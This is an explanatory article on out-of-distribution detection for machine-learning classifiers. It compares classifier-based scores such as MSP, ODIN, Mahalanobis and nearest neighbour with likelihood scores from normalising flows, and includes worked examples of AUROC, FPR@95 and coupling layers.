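# Generative and classifier-based out-of-distribution detection, and what follows when benchmarks leave likelihood methods out

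## What out-of-distribution detection asks and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Detection is needed because a model returns an output for any input in the right format. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier alone would label the selfie as some dish, possibly with high confidence. A detector lets the system decline to answer or hand the case to a person instead.

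The two main kinds of detector are classifier-based and generative. A classifier-based detector uses the outputs or internal features of a network already trained to label inputs. A generative detector uses a model of the inputs themselves and doesn't need labels. The most widely used benchmarks mainly test classifier-based detectors, and how much this matters is an open question.

Both kinds of detector usually work in two steps. The detector computes a single number for the input x, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. It flags the input as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and passes it as ID otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a standard benchmark suite, uses this convention. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reverses the score, so high values mean "familiar". Multiplying the score by −1 converts between the two conventions.

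Choosing the threshold is a separate decision from choosing the score, and it depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that a practitioner who has only ID data can still set the threshold λ so that a tolerable share of ID inputs, say 5%, triggers the alarm. However, the practitioner cannot tell from ID data alone how many OOD inputs will be missed.

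### Which differences count

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of "a different distribution" in earlier work, including the founding papers, and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability falls in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. They apply this to pairs of input and label, so a picture of a car is OOD for an animal dataset because the pair (car picture, "car") never occurs there. The definition is strict enough to exclude two overlapping bell curves. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use such a pair, with means 0 and 2 and equal spread, to illustrate ID and OOD data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

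Most papers sort differences between training and test data by what happens to the correct label. For a classifier that has learned ten classes, including "dog" but not "wolf", a photograph of a wolf is an example of semantic shift, because its correct label is not among the ten. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because it looks unlike the training photographs but its correct label is still "dog". Formally, a covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x). A semantic shift introduces labels that had zero probability in training.

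Most image benchmarks count only the wolf as OOD. According to the survey, this is because people want a classifier to handle a blurred dog, so a detector that flags one is unhelpful. But a system that reads medical scans may need to refuse anything that differs from its training images, whatever the label, and so may a game-playing agent that wasn't designed to transfer to other games. The distinction between a new class and a change in appearance also isn't always clear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier for dogs and vehicles that may in effect have learned "animal" against "vehicle". A cat is then either a new class or an unusual-looking animal, depending on how one interprets the decision boundary.

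Most of the examples and test sets come from the same few image collections. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as dog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, including wolf. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from Google Street View, and researchers use it to test both generative and classifier-based detectors. CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity faces, is often used to test generative detectors, for instance in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a benchmark with millions of images, and its usual form, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes.

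Benchmarks also group their OOD sets by distance from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the wolf is near-OOD and an SVHN house number is far-OOD. The first version of *OpenOOD*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, defines near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in semantics, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 still groups the sets for CIFAR by image content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", which matters when interpreting a new method's poor results on those sets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, by Lee and Kang, adopted the grouping in October 2026.

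Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to the word "near" in "near-OOD". For a classifier trained on dogs, a blurred dog is nearer to the training data than any wolf, yet near-OOD tests leave out such blurred images.

### Three questions that come apart

People may want an OOD detector to answer any of three questions: whether an input comes from a different distribution, whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, or whether the classifier will be wrong. The following example uses four inputs to a classifier trained on ordinary sharp photographs to tell cats from dogs. The probabilities are invented, but the airplane example comes from Li and colleagues.

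| Input | Classifier's output | Different distribution? | Unsure of the label? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with both animals in it, labelled "dog" | dog 0.55, cat 0.45 | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a small dog with pointed ears | cat 0.96, dog 0.04 | No | No | Yes |
| Heavily blurred photograph of a dog | dog 0.97, cat 0.03 | Yes (no, if only new classes count) | No | No |
| Airplane | dog 0.98, cat 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes |

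In each of the first three rows, only one question is answered "yes", and it is a different question each time. The airplane is the dangerous case because a check on the classifier's confidence does not flag it. The network learns whatever features separate cats from dogs, and if an airplane shares some of those features with dogs, the network will output "dog".

The distinction dates from the start of the modern literature, when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated error prediction and OOD detection as two related problems and tried the probability of the classifier's top label as a score for both. Later papers were less careful about it. Jaeger and colleagues observe that the stated purpose of most work on OOD detection is to catch the classifier's failures, but that this work grades detectors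 against an "outlier label" that doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. This grading penalizes a detector for flagging the pointy-eared dog.

They propose grading detectors directly on the third question. *TrustLoRA* (2025) states the resulting goal, which is to accept an input only if it belongs to a known class and the classifier labels it correctly. By that standard, the system should accept the two-animal photograph and the blurred dog and reject the other two.

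The choice of question changes which detectors look good. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared nine detectors and found that the newer ones had scored higher on earlier benchmarks mainly because they no longer flagged ID images that the classifier got wrong. That helps on the first question but hurts on the third, where the newer detectors did no better than Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. Li and colleagues start from the same mismatch but argue that the first question is the right one and that the problem with confidence scores is that they address the second. Which question matters depends on the use, since someone collecting pictures of new species needs the first answered, while someone guarding a diagnostic classifier cares more about the third.

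### What a classifier learns and what a generative model learns

A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. These probabilities sum to one over the training labels, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs must divide all the probability between those two labels even when the image shows an airplane. A generative model learns p(x), the probability density of the input itself, and the value it assigns to an input is that input's likelihood. The density must integrate to one over all possible images, so assigning more probability to airplanes leaves less for cats and dogs. p(x) therefore seems well suited to detecting inputs unlike the training data, but it carries no information about labels. A wolf and a blurred dog may both get a low likelihood, and p(x) alone cannot show which of them has a new label.

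Even a perfect p(x) would fall short of the probability that an input is OOD. Bayes' rule gives the odds as

p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)].

A generative model trained on ID data gives only p(x|ID). As Li and colleagues stress, the ratio also needs p(x|OOD), the density of the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows in advance. The classifier's p(y|x) does not appear in the formula. Each family of detectors therefore relies on a substitute for the quantity it needs, and experiments have to show how good that substitute is.

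### AUROC

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

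It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose three ID images get the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and three OOD images get 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image.

- The OOD image at 0.4 beats only the ID image at 0.1, which makes one correctly ordered pair.
- The OOD image at 0.7 beats all three ID images, which makes three.
- The OOD image at 0.9 also beats all three.

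Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

Multiplying all six scores by −1 changes the AUROC to 2/9, about 0.22. The scores still contain the same information, so an AUROC far below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, not random. Likelihoods sometimes produce this reversal. Bomatter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.105 for a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.980 with the two datasets swapped. Flipping the sign would raise the first AUROC to 0.895 but lower the second to 0.020.

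A score can separate ID from OOD inputs and still have an AUROC near 0.5, because AUROC measures only how consistently one group scores higher than the other. For example, if the ID scores are 4, 5 and 6 and the OOD scores are 1, 2, 8 and 9, six of the twelve ID-OOD pairs are in order, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Flagging every score below 3 or above 7 would still classify all seven inputs correctly.

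Li and colleagues tested a real example of the case in the first row of the table above, using ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given more than one valid label. These photographs are ID by construction, but classifiers are unsure about them. Confidence-type scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

### FPR@95 and the choice of the positive class

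AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Papers therefore often also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of the "positive" class correctly, then reports the share of the other class that it misclassifies, so a lower FPR@95 is better.

Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. The first OpenOOD treats ID as positive, so its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as positive, so its threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

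The six scores from the worked example show how much the two can differ. With three images per class, the closest we can get to 95% is all three. A threshold just above 0.6 keeps every ID image but lets through one of the three OOD images, the one scored 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches every OOD image but flags two of the three ID images. The same detector therefore has an error rate of 33% or 67%, and either could appear in a table under the same heading.

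AUROC does not depend on which class is called positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order. FPR@95 does depend on that choice, so figures from two papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines it. Li and colleagues, for example, keep 95% of ID images and report an average FPR@95 above 60% for confidence-type scores on ImageNet classifiers, which means that most of the OOD images were accepted as ID.

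### A score belongs to a pair of datasets

Either number measures how well a detector separates one ID dataset from one OOD dataset, and the two datasets may differ in ways that have little to do with novelty, image size being a well-known example. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the lower-resolution images, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. The detector was detecting the blur that enlarging introduces.

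Lee and Kang measured a related problem in detectors that are fitted using some OOD data. They fitted a linear rule to the internal features of CIFAR-100 classifiers. The AUROC was 0.945 when the fitting data included other images from the OOD dataset used for testing. When that whole dataset was left out, the AUROC fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no OOD data, because much of what the rule had learned was how to recognise particular datasets.

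## Scores computed from a trained classifier

A classifier handles an image in two stages. Most of the network turns the image x into a list of numbers h, its features. The last layer then computes one number for each class c, the logit z_c = w_c·h + b_c, using weights w_c and an offset b_c that it learned for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

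The classifier already performs these steps, together called a forward pass, to choose a label. A post-hoc score is a further calculation on h, the logits or the probabilities. It does not change the network's weights, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of recent methods, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish such scores from approaches that design the training itself to make detection easier.

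### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. With the sign flipped so that high values mean "unfamiliar", it is

S(x) = −max_c p(c|x).

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs and trucks, and gives image A the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the top probability is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976. Image B gets the logits 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so the top probability is 0.547. The score is the negative of the top probability, which is −0.976 for A and −0.547 for B. With a threshold of −0.7, the detector accepts A and flags B as out-of-distribution.

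Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from each of A's logits gives 2, −2 and −3. The top probability is still 0.976, although the largest logit is now no higher than B's. Some scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The maximum-logit score uses the largest logit directly, and the energy score combines all the logits.

The top probability is a poor measure of how sure one should be, but it can still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average top probability was 91%. The score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits got an even higher probability. It worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a classifier trained on posts from 15 newsgroups, the AUROC for separating posts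 in those groups from posts in five others was only 0.75.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to MSP and called the result ODIN. One is to divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_T(c|x) = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

With N classes and a large T, the top probability is approximately (1/N) × [1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T], so the ranking depends on how far the largest logit is above the mean. That gap is 3 for image A and 0.67 for image B, and at T = 1000 their top probabilities are 0.3343 and 0.3336. The difference is tiny, but AUROC depends only on the order. A large T helps with confident predictions, whose ordinary softmax probabilities are all just below 1. Temperature is also used for calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often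 a classifier is right, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration needs a much milder T.

ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it. If ŷ is the predicted label, the altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_T(ŷ|x)).

The method shifts each pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, then runs the altered image x̃ through the network again. The score is −max_c p_T(c|x̃). This works because the shift tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for OOD ones.

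ODIN cut the FPR@95 (the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little, but a practitioner may have no OOD images to tune on.

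### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

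S(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose the features are uncorrelated along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A displacement of 5 units from the class mean adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to a test image's score if it is along the first axis, and (5/1)² = 25 if it is along the second.

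This score amounts to a feature density. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the log-density under the nearest class is −S(x)/2 plus a constant. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give exactly the softmax formula for the label probabilities. This makes the assumption natural but doesn't prove that a real network's features follow it.

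For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.899 with MSP, 0.939 with the plain Mahalanobis score and 0.967 with ODIN. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.983 by adding a perturbation like ODIN's, and to 0.991 by also combining distances from several layers of the network.

Nearest-neighbour scores drop the assumption about the shape of the classes. A common version scales every feature vector to length 1, writing h̄ = h/‖h‖, and finds the k-th closest training image:

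S(x) = ‖h̄ − h̄_(k)‖,

where h̄_(k) is that training image's scaled feature vector. Setting k above 1 keeps a single odd training image from making its whole neighbourhood look familiar.

Activation-shaping methods change the features before the last layer turns them into logits. ReAct clips unusually large values, while ASH removes some values and rescales the rest. After applying either method, researchers usually compute the energy score.

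These methods all need a classifier trained on labelled data, but they don't require training a second model. MSP needs almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. ODIN needs a gradient and another forward pass for each test image. The Mahalanobis score needs one pass over the training set to compute the means and covariance. A nearest-neighbour detector must store and search the training features, which for ImageNet means more than a million vectors.

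### The argument that no such score can be enough

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't repair these detectors, because the information they need may be missing from the network. Their argument about features has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes, and gives it no reason to learn others.
2. An input from a new class may share those features with one of the training classes.
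3. If two inputs have the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both.
4. Where ID and OOD features overlap, every such score must therefore make errors.

The third step is simple arithmetic, but it applies only to scores computed from the same layer. ODIN also uses a gradient with respect to the image, and some scores use earlier layers, which may preserve differences that the last layer has lost. The first step is more open to dispute because training doesn't necessarily remove surplus features, even if it doesn't reward them. The amount of overlap in a real network therefore has to be measured.

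Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

To measure the overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and extracted their features for both ID and OOD images. They then trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on these features, using ID and OOD labels that a real detector would not have. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining gap to a perfect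 AUROC irreducible error. With the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images, the gap on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5 percentage points.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, and the gap is best read as an estimate. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary through feature space, and a nearest-neighbour score might separate groups that no flat boundary can. The oracle could also overstate how separable the groups are. The linear rule that Lee and Kang fitted to CIFAR-100 features owed much of its success to recognising particular datasets, and an oracle fitted to one OOD dataset could benefit in the same way.

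Overlap was only one source of error, and often not the main one. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only the feature directions that best served each OOD dataset, which they could identify because they had the OOD images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped one vision transformer, a widely used type of network, detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. The features contained useful information, but finding it required knowing what the OOD images would look like.

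Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and images. A linear rule fitted with the correct ID and OOD labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted on ID data alone matched it. On four tests with a document classifier, though, the best ID-only detector fell short by only 0.05 to 0.10. Balachandran also found that a badly built test can make a detector look as if it has failed. In one of the document tests, the supposedly new class, memos, had been among the training classes, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.555. Retraining the classifier without memos raised the AUROC to 0.937.

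### Uncertainty about the label

Another problem is that logit scores treat an uncertain label as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The ImageNet photographs with several valid labels, described earlier, therefore score as unfamiliar even though they are familiar. Li and colleagues also found the opposite case in the "striped" class of Textures, where classifiers labelled the patterns as confidently as ordinary ImageNet photographs and logit scores did about as well as guessing.

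Such errors are common. The FPR@95 mentioned earlier averaged more than 60% across tests of 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, but the rate varied widely. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the new images with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model.

For their language test, they took a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. Detectors using logit scores accepted at least 95% of the new pairs. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the captions dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift that the model may handle correctly. Accepting these pairs is an error only if the user wants to detect a change in the source of the text.

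Several common remedies leave the basic problem in place, according to Li and colleagues:

- **Averaging over many plausible models.** This captures uncertainty caused by limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, whereas the number of possible unfamiliar inputs does not.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
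- **Training on outliers.** This teaches the network to be unsure about a chosen set of OOD images. It improved detection on most semantic-shift tests with a CIFAR-10 classifier, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on images that had changed only in appearance.

### What the scores can still do

Even if some errors are unavoidable, there are now few on many tests of semantic shift. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) applied 21 post-hoc scores to EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier. The lowest FPR@95 on each dataset was 1.2% for plants from iNaturalist, 16.9% for NINCO (whose makers checked every image by hand) and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. These figures are far below the averages of over 60% that Li and colleagues reported.

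They are also somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best of 21 scores separately for each dataset requires knowing the answers in advance, which a practitioner doesn't. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so the "new" classes weren't new to the network. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared 54 models. Networks that had trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, though their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. They accept that broad pretraining generally helps, since a network that has seen more kinds of things learns more kinds of features. Why a detector works may not matter to a user, as long as pretraining also covered the kinds of unfamiliar inputs the detector receives.

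Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They re-examined validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and confirmed that 655 of them show objects outside those classes. For example, ImageNet had labelled a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an electric ray. On these images the best score for EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 65.0%, and none of the eight classifiers they tried got below 64%. The photographs went through the same collection process as the ID images, so differences in how the two sets were gathered can't help a detector. But people had already mistaken these objects for ImageNet classes, so the result shows how post-hoc scores do on the most confusable new objects, not on new objects in general.

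The same study also supports the point that useful information can be present but hard to find. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match images with written labels. With one of these, SigLIP2-g, the best logit score had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. Adding the correct names of the new objects to the list of labels reduced this to 6.0%, so the model could recognise most of the new objects when their names were on the list. Names that a language model had guessed without seeing the answers reduced it only to about 51%.

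A score that confuses uncertainty with novelty is helpful to someone who mainly wants to catch wrong labels. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how much different scores confuse the two, averaging over 56 ImageNet classifiers and a range of OOD datasets. One of the scores was GRAM, which is based on statistics of the activations in many layers. The table gives the AUROC for three comparisons.

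| Score | Correctly labelled ID images against OOD images | Mislabelled ID images against OOD images | Correctly labelled against mislabelled ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

MSP is good at finding the classifier's mistakes, so it often fails to separate them from new objects. GRAM is no better than chance at finding mistakes, and it separates new objects from familiar images equally well whether or not the classifier labelled the familiar images correctly. So not every score computed from a classifier has the confusion that Li and colleagues describe in logit scores. The averages include very easy OOD sets, such as handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence of how well GRAM would do on lookalikes.

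### The same score on differently trained classifiers

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores on each of 56 classifiers, using eight OOD datasets. The classifiers were all ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet images, and they differed only in the training recipe. For example, some were trained on images altered to fool them, and others on blends of two photographs.

Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found this only for classifiers up to the accuracy of the standard recipe, about 76%. Among these, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among more accurate classifiers it was −0.08, a very weak negative relationship. Individual scores differed more than the average shows. ReAct and SCALE, another activation-shaping method, lost much of their advantage on the more accurate classifiers,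 while GRAM hardly changed.

The likely reason is that modern training recipes alter the quantities these scores depend on. Blending images and similar techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between the scores of ID and OOD images. ReAct's clipping suits networks trained in the standard way, but it may act on the wrong activations when a recipe changes which ones are unusual.

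In a statistical breakdown of all the results, the kind of OOD dataset explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of classifier and score explained another 21%, more than either the classifier or the score did by itself. A ranking of detectors on one classifier may therefore not hold for another, even with the same architecture and training images. For classifiers trained with heavily modified recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour and GRAM, because these varied less.

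The best score for detecting new classes also depends on the classifier's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and on vision transformers. Simple scores based on the probabilities, including MSP, were best at finding misclassified images on both. For new classes, the maximum logit and the energy score led on the convolutional networks when the OOD images were close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features led when the images were farther away. On the transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few main directions of variation reconstruct an image's features.

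Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new classifier without using any OOD images. They measured how tightly each class's training features cluster around their mean, along with related properties, and used these measurements to shortlist scores. The method worked when they developed it on one convolutional network and applied it to another. The best score on each shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than always using the best single score did. On vision transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as theirs.

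## Scores computed from normalising flows and other likelihood models

Unlike the scores described so far, a likelihood score needs no labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the usual procedure, which has three steps:

1. Fit a generative model p(x) to ID inputs.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of some ID inputs kept out of training, and use these values to set a threshold with a tolerable rate of false alarms.
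3. Flag a new input if its log-likelihood is below that threshold.

The OOD score is therefore S(x) = −log p(x). *FlowGuard* (2026) applies this score to queries sent to an intrusion detector for energy systems. An attacker can send synthetic queries and use the answers to train a copy of the detector. The system sets an accepted range of likelihoods from legitimate queries and flags any query that falls below it. *FlowGuard* warns that users must check, for each model and dataset, whether low likelihood indicates an unfamiliar input, because such inputs sometimes get higher likelihoods than the training data, as SVHN images did under the CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier.

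Flagging low density is the best possible rule when OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The odds given earlier depend on the input only through the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x|ID), and in this case the numerator is constant, so the ratio depends only on p(x|ID). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that no other score can then have a higher AUROC. The condition is unrealistic for images, because picking every pixel evenly at random produces static, and the OOD inputs people worry about are mostly photographs or scans. The result makes low density a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the OOD inputs, but it does not guarantee good detection on a particular set such as SVHN.

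### What a normalising flow computes

A normalising flow is an invertible function f, usually a neural network, that turns an input x into noise z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. Training adjusts f until the converted training inputs look like draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables formula, given here as in Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), *Density estimation using Real NVP*:

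log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|.

The first term is the log-density of the noise z that corresponds to x. For a Gaussian, it is highest at z = 0 and falls with distance from there.

The second term corrects for stretching. J_f(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f's outputs with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. A small region around x must hold the same probability as the region that f maps it to (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*), so if f doubles the region's volume, the density at x is twice the density at z.

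The one-dimensional flow z = (x − 3)/2, with z standard normal, has derivative 1/2 everywhere, so the second term of the log-likelihood, log |dz/dx|, is always log(1/2) ≈ −0.69.

| x | z | Log-density of the noise | Log of the stretch factor | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −2.04 | −0.69 | −2.74 |
| 9 | 3 | −5.42 | −0.69 | −6.11 |

This model is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A log-likelihood threshold of −3.53 flags the 5% of its samples that fall below −0.92 or above 6.92, so the detector passes x = 6 and flags x = 9. The stretch factor is constant here and doesn't affect the ranking, but a flow for images stretches some regions more than others, so its ranking depends on both terms.

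Maximum likelihood training adjusts f to raise the average of log p(x) over the training inputs. Shrinking the inputs towards the peak of the Gaussian raises the first term but lowers the second, and stretching them does the reverse. Suppose the data have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and compare the flow above with z = (x − 3)/20. The average of the first term rises from −1.42 to −0.92, but the second term falls from −0.69 to −3.00. The average log-likelihood therefore falls from −2.11 to −3.92, so the first flow is better under this training objective.

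Papamakarios and colleagues also prove that a flow can turn Gaussian noise into almost any well-behaved distribution. Their proof shows that such a flow exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a flow models a continuous range, so it could reach unlimited likelihood by concentrating its density on the whole numbers. To prevent this, researchers add random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the noise gives the same image a slightly different z on every pass.

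Papers usually report likelihoods for images in bits per dimension, which is −log p(x) divided by the number of dimensions and by log 2. Dinh and colleagues reached 3.49 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so this is an average log-likelihood of about −7,430. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension changes the log-likelihood by about 21 and the density by a factor of more than a billion.

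The change-of-variables formula also implies that density depends on how the input is measured. Suppose a positive quantity x has density exp(−x). The density is 0.905 at x = 0.1 and 0.135 at x = 2, so 2 looks more unusual. If we record the logarithm of x instead, the density becomes x·exp(−x), which is 0.090 at x = 0.1 and 0.271 at x = 2, so 0.1 now looks more unusual, although the data are the same. Järve and colleagues stress this dependence, which also affects their own result, since OOD inputs that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates are not in another. They suspect that some choice of coordinates always makes the OOD inputs uniform, but finding it seems to require knowing what the OOD inputs are.

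### Coupling layers

Computing the Jacobian of an arbitrary network with D inputs and D outputs takes D passes through the network, and computing the determinant then takes on the order of D³ operations. For a CIFAR-10 image, D³ is about 29 billion, and training would need a new determinant for every image at every step.

The flow that Dinh and colleagues built, Real NVP, avoids this cost with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x_a and x_b. It copies the first part and uses it to rescale and shift the second:

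y_a = x_a

y_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a),

where the multiplication is element by element, and s and t are neural networks.

The Jacobian is triangular because the copied part y_a doesn't depend on x_b, and each element of y_b depends on only one element of x_b. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which are 1 for each copied element and exp(s_i) for each rescaled one. The log-determinant is therefore the sum of the outputs of s, which the layer has already computed. The derivatives of s and t appear only off the diagonal and don't affect the determinant, so both networks can be arbitrarily complex.

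For example, let x = (1, 2) and suppose the networks return s = 0.5 and t = −1 when given the first number. The output is (1, 2 × 1.649 − 1) = (1, 2.297), and the log-determinant is 0.5. The first number is still 1, so we can invert the layer by computing s and t from it again, without inverting the networks. The second number is then (2.297 + 1)/1.649 = 2.
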